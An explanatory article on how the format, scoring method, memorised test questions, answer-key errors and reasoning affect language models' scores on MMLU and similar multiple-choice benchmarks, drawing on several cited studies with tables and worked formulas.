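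The change also alters the task. On an ordinary question, a model only has to rank the pancreas above the other organs. Once the pancreas is gone, the liver may be the most plausible organ left, and the model has to reject it anyway. A model can have enough knowledge to rank the options correctly but not enough to reject all the wrong ones. The new option is also debatable when a question asks for the best or most likely answer, because removing that answer makes another one the best of those listed.

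The evidence that the models had memorised MMLU is weak. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made the same change to a Spanish university entrance test that had never been public. The models still lost 50% of their scores, so remembering test questions can't be the main cause of the drop. The loss on MMLU was 7 points larger, which could come from memorised questions, but the tests also differ in difficulty and subject.

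In the paper's averages, the drop is smaller in a test's original language, where a model is more likely to have seen the questions, although the paper says it is larger. On MMLU, originally in English, the drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the entrance test, originally in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

"Memorisation" in the paper also covers any learned link between a question and the words of its answer. Knowing that the pancreas makes insulin could count, even though MMLU was meant to test that kind of knowledge. The drops don't show how much of a model's score came from such facts and how much from copies of the test.

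Reasoning before answering probably helps a model reject the wrong options one by one. DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in the study, had the smallest drops. DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 6 points lower than the similarly sized Llama-3-70B on the original questions but twice as high on the changed ones, so its advantage probably doesn't come from more stored knowledge.

### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

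People usually find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce it. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list with Auckland, Jakarta and Suva, either because they recognise the name or because they know the other three cities aren't in Australia. A list can also let people check the choices instead of solving the problem. A student who can't solve x³ + x = 130 can try the choices 3, 4, 5 and 6 and find that 5 works.

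Answer choices also help language models. Even cloze scoring limits the answer to one of the options. When the model has to write its own answer, it has no options to choose from, and the tester has to recognise a correct answer even when it is worded unexpectedly.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model answers the question without seeing the options. A second language model then reads the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. Having the reference makes judging easier because the second model needs less knowledge of the subject.

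They compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics problems where a program can reliably check written answers. To measure agreement with that program, they used Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction matters when most answers get the same mark. If two graders agree on 90% of replies and each marks half of them correct, chance agreement is 50% and π is 0.80. If they still agree on 90% but each marks 90% correct, chance agreement is 82% and π is 0.44.

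The results for answers from Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | Agreement with the checking program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grading without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model chose the right option but got the problem wrong when it had to write the answer. This matters a great deal for judging whether a model can solve such problems unaided, but it is weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because a model, like a person, may know a fact but need a cue to retrieve it.

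Chandak and colleagues also had people grade models' written answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Answer matching with recent models, even small ones, agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Several models changed rank when they had to write their answers, and tests that looked nearly solved as multiple choice showed more room for improvement in the written format. Answer matching cost no more than multiple-choice evaluation.

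Like cloze scoring, answer matching works only for questions that make sense without their options. The questions must also have a specific answer, so the researchers removed questions that didn't meet both conditions. Because the remaining questions don't cover the same material as the full test, comparing formats requires multiple-choice scores on those same questions.

### Training on several formats

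In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with questions from MMLU and five other tests. They used four language models to screen 80,694 questions for ones that would work without options, which left 30,669. After rewriting and further checks, 11,842 remained, or 15% of the original set. Each question had multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions, with three wordings of each version. A model passed a version if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

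They tested GLM4-9B, an open model, on 2,366 of the questions and used the others for training. One copy trained only on multiple-choice questions. Another trained on the same number of examples, but with 30% of the questions in all four formats. The results, in percent, were:

| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
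| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Mixed formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |

Practice with multiple choice raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not change the open score. This fits the evidence in the previous section that practice can raise an MMLU score without adding much knowledge.

Mixed practice raised the open score by 4 points, although the test questions were new to the model. The model may have learned to use knowledge it couldn't express before, or to phrase its answers in a way the graders accepted. Three language models graded the open answers by majority vote, and their grades matched human ones on 95% of a sample of 200 replies. The rewriting was less reliable, as human reviewers found that about 8% of the rewritten questions no longer clearly fitted their reference answer, which would lower scores in any format.

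Liu and colleagues also report that the untrained model passed 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four. Guessing inflates the higher figure. A model that guessed independently each time would pass half of the true/false questions and about 16% of the multiple-choice ones, so it would pass about 58% of the questions in at least one format. The 12.1% is much harder to reach by luck, because two of the formats require the model to write the answer. A larger version with 32 billion parameters passed 26.0% of the questions in all four formats.

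### Memorised test questions

A model can also answer correctly because it saw the same question and answer in training. MMLU and many of its sources are public, so copies may well be in the training data. If a model answers a share m of the questions from memory of the test, the formula becomes

accuracy = m + (1 − m)[kb + (1 − kb)g]

The model in the first section that knows 60% of the answers and delivers 95% of those scores 67.8%. If it had also memorised a random tenth of the test, it would score 71.0%. The extra points don't reflect stored knowledge as defined here, because a memorised answer may not help when a question about the same fact is worded differently.

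Rewriting the questions is one way to look for this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, had GPT-4 Turbo reword each MMLU question and its options, add irrelevant context and write a fifth, wrong option. They also shuffled the options. The table's last column applies the blind-guessing formula, with g at 0.25 before the changes and 0.20 after. It shows how much of the knowledge a model delivered on the original test was missing from its new score.

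| Model | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Drop in points | Share of delivered knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.4 | 68.9 | 15.5 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.1 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 21% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 67.3 | 63.3 | 4.0 | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 67.0 | 55.6 | 11.5 | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 55.2 | 11.3 | 20% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 56.9 | 49.7 | 7.2 | 13% |

Zhu and colleagues say that GPT-4 Turbo shows the strongest signs of memorised data. It lost the most points, but it also started with the highest score, and its loss as a share of that score was close to that of three other models. Either all four had memorised a similar share of the test, or the new questions were harder because they add context that can distract a model and a fifth option that can mislead it.

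Some rewritten questions were also faulty. Human reviewers judged that 94% of a sample still asked the same thing and that 97% still had the right answer. These faults probably explain only a few points, since Yi-34B's score fell by just 4 on the same test.

As a control, the researchers collected 30 new reasoning questions that no model could have memorised. GPT-4 scored 60% on both the original and rewritten versions, which suggests that rewriting doesn't make questions harder. But a 15-point drop on 30 questions is only four or five answers, so the control could easily have missed one. It also provides little evidence about factual questions, where rewording might matter more.

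In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) leaked questions to models on purpose. For each model, they chose 600 questions that it got wrong and seemed not to have seen, trained it on 300 of them, and checked which detection methods could tell those 300 from the rest.

One method for detecting leaked questions shows the model the options and only the last seven words of the question, assuming that it can answer correctly only if it remembers the rest. On MMLU, the method's F1 score, which combines missed leaks and false alarms, was between 51 and 69% for the four models. Flagging every question as leaked would score 67%. The options-only results help explain the failure, since a model can often answer from the options without having seen the question.

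Another method has the model write out the answer options and flags a question if the model reproduces at least one of them. This method scored between 82 and 88%. Hidayat and colleagues then applied it to all of MMLU with several well-known models. They removed the 6,547 of 14,042 questions (47%) that at least one model had both reproduced in this way and answered correctly.

That figure doesn't mean that models had memorised nearly half of MMLU, because the method often flags questions with predictable options, such as "True, False". Moral Scenarios had the most flagged questions, probably because all its questions use the same four combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong". Reproducing the options also doesn't prove that a model remembers the answer. DeepSeek-7B answered only 39% of its flagged questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B 51%.

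All the models scored lower on the remaining questions, but the researchers had removed only flagged questions that the model answered correctly, which would lower scores even without any memorisation. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the method flags 30 at random. The model will have answered about 21 of those correctly, and removing only these 21 lowers its score from 70% to 62% (49 of 79). When Hidayat and colleagues removed all the flagged questions, including those the models got wrong, some scores rose.

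The order of the models hardly changed under either rule. The only difference was at the top, where Gemini 2.0 Flash came first when only correctly answered questions were removed, and GPT-4o narrowly overtook it when all the flagged questions were removed.

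## How much does format still matter for current models?

Ordinary format changes usually move the scores of strong recent models by a point or two, but an unsuitable scoring method can still cut a capable model's score by more than half. Even a point or two matters on MMLU because the best scores are close together and near the highest score the answer key allows.

### The best scores and how developers got them

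High MMLU scores come from different procedures:

| Model | Score (%) | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.9 | No examples, written reasoning |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | No examples, written reasoning |
| Gemini Ultra | 90.0 | Written reasoning with "uncertainty routing" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 87.6 | Five examples, letter only |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | Five examples |

OpenAI published the scores for o3 and GPT-4.1, and Stanford CRFM gives both scores for Google's Gemini Ultra. The Claude score is the highest in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, which records 71 models' answers under Stanford's HELM program. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have few points left to gain.

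Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with the 86.4% that GPT-4 had scored with five examples and no special method. When both models had five examples, GPT-4 led by 2.7 points. Gemini Ultra's score was then also below the 89.8% estimated for human experts, which its 90.0% had exceeded.

By 2024, developers were reporting scores on harder versions of MMLU alongside the original. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tests Meta's instruction-tuned models on MMLU with five examples and no reasoning, MMLU-Pro with five examples and reasoning, and an internal multilingual version of MMLU. The largest Llama 3 base model scored 85.2% on MMLU and 61.6% on MMLU-Pro, so the newer test left more room for improvement. Researchers studying evaluation still commonly use MMLU, including in two 2026 studies described below.

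### Developers' scores and HELM's scores

In 2024, Stanford CRFM used HELM to test 25 models on MMLU, giving every model the same five examples per subject, and compared the results with the developers' own scores. The two scores were within 2 points of each other for 18 models, and the median difference was 1.2 points. HELM scores were lower by 3.5 points for Mistral 7B, 4.0 for GPT-4 and 5.0 for Claude 2.1.

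All eight closed models scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points. Of the 17 open models, 13 scored higher than reported, and the group averaged 0.5 points higher. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that suited their models. HELM's prompt also suits models that just continue a text. The researchers had to rewrite it as a conversation for Claude 2 because Anthropic's interface rejected it, and they had to tell Claude 3 to give only a letter because it replied in full sentences.

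A standard prompt makes scores easier to reproduce, but it doesn't affect all models equally. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B by 0.9 points in the developers' own figures but trailed it by 4.3 points with HELM's standard prompt.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity comes from how they score the answers. They gave seven models questions from six tests, not including MMLU, in 12 templates each. On the multiple-choice tests, they scored four open models both by the log-likelihoods of the options and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the model's written reply matched the correct answer.

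On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when scored with log-likelihoods. The standard deviation was 28 points with log-likelihoods and 0.5 points with the judge.

The models' ranking also became more stable across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from human graders, who marked Gemma-2-9B's replies to 50 questions per test.

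| Test | Correlation, log-likelihoods | Correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The templates probably explain much of the problem with log-likelihoods. Five of the 12 require the model to put its choice after a phrase such as "I have chosen option". If the scorer checked for the option immediately after the prompt, it checked the wrong position, as in Verma's 21.1% result. An extraction rule also often missed correct answers from Qwen3.6, the 2026 model, which fits this explanation.

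A judge isn't always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 both with the judge and with a rule that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones. The multiple-choice results can't show how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from letting the models write their answers, because both changed at once.

The human grading also shows that the template can change the model's answers, not only how they are scored. On 24 of the 50 graduate-level GPQA-Diamond questions, at least one template changed whether Gemma-2-9B was right. The model's total score stayed fairly stable because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

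### When models change their answers

Meta tested how format affects its Llama 3 base models on MMLU by varying the option labels, the letters of the example answers, the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. The labels included the symbols and rare characters that had lowered the accuracy of all 11 models in the study by Alzahrani and colleagues. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the models as "very robust", especially the largest, with 405 billion parameters. However, Meta was testing its own models, and it compared total scores, which can hide changes in individual answers.

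*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* also finds that, on MMLU, larger models are less sensitive to the prompt than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than base models. Adding one worked example substantially reduced sensitivity.

A much less reassuring result comes from Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, who gave 12 open instruction-tuned models 3,679 questions, 1,000 of them from MMLU, in 26 set-ups. In 24 of these, the model wrote its answer, with four layouts and six orders of the options. The other two used cloze scoring. These are some of the scores, in percent:

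| Model | Standard set-up | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0 | 30.6 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2 | 52.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9 | 55.9 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 45.8 | 64.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.9 | 47.6 | 66.1 |

Most models' highest scores are barely above their standard ones, so the wide ranges come almost entirely from set-ups that lower scores. The lowest scores probably come from cloze scoring, which is known to understate what strong models know. When Parupudi changed one part of the set-up at a time, the scoring method mattered most. On average, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly in the standard set-up. They were right in all six orders of the options on 60%, in all the layouts on 40%, and under both kinds of scoring on 31%.

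The option-order result is the clearest evidence that the models changed their answers. Under the formula from the first section, a model that scores 75% and guesses blindly when it doesn't know would be right in all six orders on about 67% of the questions. The observed figure was 60%, which leaves a gap of 7 points to be explained by partial knowledge and effects of the order itself. Part of that gap may come from TruthfulQA, which supplied 679 of the questions. Its correct answer always came first in the standard order, which would help any model that favours A.

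Parupudi also reports that four of the 12 models come first in at least one set-up. Two of them win 24 of the 26 set-ups, and the other two win one each, by one question and by three. One of those two is Mixtral, which is normally eleventh. It never scored above 66.1%, so the stronger models must have done unusually badly in the set-up it won, all scoring below that.

He claims more broadly that neighbouring models tie on the questions that both answer consistently, so their order depends on questions where the set-up matters. His method partly causes that result. A model that guesses has less than a 0.1% chance of being wrong 26 times in a row, so few questions count as consistently wrong. Most of the consistent questions are therefore ones that both models always get right, so they must tie on them.

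### Tests of closed models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 alongside open models. They made small changes to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and checked that the questions could still be answered. The table shows how many points the average score over the six tests changed when the prompts included no worked examples. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

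| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | −4.3 | −9.3 | −7.5 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Spaces around the prompt | +1.5 | +0.8 | −5.4 |
| Line breaks around the prompt | +1.0 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| A persona for the model | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Free paraphrase | +0.1 | −4.6 | −0.2 |

Typos lowered all three models' scores the most, but they also make the question harder to read, so the loss isn't purely due to format. On MMLU alone, typos lowered Claude's score by about 2%. Quotation marks, spaces and line breaks leave the question intact, and they changed Claude's and GPT-5's averages by less than 2 points.

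GPT-5's other results are odd because very different changes lowered its score by similar amounts. Apart from typos and missing words, every change to the wording or context lowered it by 3.6 to 5.7 points, even extra spaces around punctuation. This suggests that those runs had something else in common, perhaps a problem with reading the answers. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they can't separate the effect of a change from variation between runs. GPT-5 also averaged 74.0% on the unchanged tests, below Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so it clearly wasn't at its best with minimal reasoning.

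Some of the losses among open models must come from replies the scorer couldn't read, since it accepted only a letter inside a special tag. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 10.7% with worked examples and added quotation marks, well below chance.

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's marks into two parts, one from differences in difficulty between questions and one from changes to the prompt. If pᵢ is the share of versions in which a model answers question i correctly, then

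variation from the prompt = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the variation due to the prompt, and one that it gets right half the time adds the most. On MMLU, this variation made up over half of the total. That share reflects how often the marks on individual questions change, and it can be large even when the total score is stable. Suppose a model is always right on 81% of the questions, always wrong on 1%, and right half the time on the remaining 18%. Its average score is 90%, and the prompt accounts for exactly half of the variation (0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045, out of a total of 0.09). If the 18% change independently, the total score would hardly change from one prompt to another.

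When a model is nearly always right, changing the prompt format can correct few answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using no special prompt, an expert persona, and a strict answer format. Across these prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8% and 98.6%. The test covers reading and logic rather than stored knowledge, so the models' scores might vary more with the prompt on questions about obscure facts.

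Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also finds that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. It tried different prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so the standard error of a single run is about 3 points, and chance could explain the range.

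For open models, Epoch AI found that the hosting companies were a larger source of error. Some returned empty or truncated replies, and Epoch's comparison counted failed requests as wrong answers. Such failures can lower a score, just as an unsuitable extraction rule does, and a better prompt won't fix them.

### How much two points matter

These differences show how format effects compare with sampling error and with the gaps between models:

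| Comparison | Size in points |
|---|---|
| Standard error of a 90% MMLU score | 0.25 |
| HELM against developers' scores, median of 25 models | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-14B under three compatible scoring methods | 2.0 |
| Gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini Ultra under two procedures | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o with 30 separators | 45.6 |

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calculates a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus

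1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

where S is the score and N the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 14,042 questions, this gives half a point either way. The report warns that the true uncertainty is larger, because the choice of questions isn't the only thing that can vary.

When two models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the gap between their scores depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 8% of the 14,042 questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.08/14,042), or 0.24 points. A 2-point gap is then more than eight standard errors, so a statistical test would rule out luck in the choice of questions, but not the possibility that the prompt suits one model better than the other.

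A gap this large can reorder the top of a ranking. In Stanford AIMS Lab's data, Claude 3 Opus, two versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B rank fourth to seventh, with scores within 0.22 points of each other, or about 30 questions. Gaining two points would move the lowest of them from seventh to third, and losing two would move the highest from fourth to ninth.

### Errors in the answer key

Some MMLU questions have no fair answer, so even a model that knew everything would lose marks. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all the questions are faulty:

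| Fault | Share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42 |
| No correct option | 0.62 |
| Unclear options | 0.44 |

Faults are much more common in some subjects than in others. In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and the answer key was wrong for 33. In College Chemistry, the key was wrong for 21. Some of those errors occurred because a question that ran over several lines had been split, so that part of it became option A.

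These figures allow a rough estimate of the highest score that knowledge alone could produce. A model that knew every answer would lose all 1.42 points where the key is wrong, about 0.5 points where no option is correct and it had to guess, and about 0.8 points where two options are correct but the key accepts only one. That leaves 97.3%. If it also had to guess on every unclear question, it would score about 95%. At 92.9%, o3 is only 2 to 4 points below these estimates, so a 2-point format effect is about half to nearly all of the remaining gap.

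A score well above 97% would suggest that a model had learned the answer key, including its mistakes. Gema and colleagues see possible signs of this in Professional Law and Formal Logic, where models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. The evidence is weak because most of the faulty questions in those subjects have more than one correct option, so a model can agree with the key without having seen the question before.

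Removing faulty questions also changed the rankings, though some large changes in rank reflected only small differences in score. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from sixteenth to joint first, but only 43 sound questions remained, and the ten models in the comparison all answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly.

Other changes can't come from the answer key. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on all 131 Human Sexuality questions (about 48 correct) but 94% on the 83 sound ones (78 correct). Removing questions can't add 30 correct answers, so the two scores must come from different sets of replies. In Stanford AIMS Lab's records, the entries for two Gemini 1.5 models are blank on a question about how Judaism regards sexuality, which 93% of models answered correctly. A safety filter may have blocked the replies, in which case the low score is weak evidence of what the model knew.

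### What reasoning before the answer adds

Letting a model reason before it answers can raise its MMLU score for a reason that is neither format skill nor stored knowledge alone. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared direct answers with reasoned ones for 14 models on 20 datasets. They adapted the rule for extracting answers to each model and dataset to keep unreadable replies rare. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. On the other questions, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

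Their review of 110 earlier papers shows the same pattern. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic, but only 0.7 on everything else. Most of MMLU's questions are outside STEM, so reasoning helps little on much of the test. One exception in the review is Moral Scenarios, where each question requires two separate judgements that the model has to combine.

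Sprague and colleagues studied why reasoning helps by separating planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write plans for math and logic problems as programs or sets of logical statements. Models generally did better when they worked through the plan step by step than when they answered right after writing it. Running the plan through a Python interpreter or logic solver usually worked better still. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore comes from keeping track of intermediate steps.

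Writing out the steps might have prevented GPT-3's early mistake with (1 + 1) × 2, because the model already knew the rule. Working through a question this way raises k in the first section's formula, since k covers answers that a model works out as well as those it recalls. To measure recall alone, a tester would do better to compare direct answers or leave out questions that need calculation.

Reasoning can also reduce format problems, as it did in the earlier test of answer letters with and without a preceding space. The gap between a model's score when it answers with just a letter and its score when it reasons first can therefore reflect both extra calculation and fewer format problems.

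In newer tests by Romanou and colleagues, reasoning before answering fixed about 2.4 times as many of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as it made wrong. But it helped little on MathQA, a mathematics test, where Sprague and colleagues' findings would predict a clear benefit. Reasoning also reduced the average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, and the reasoning itself got worse when the question contained these changes.
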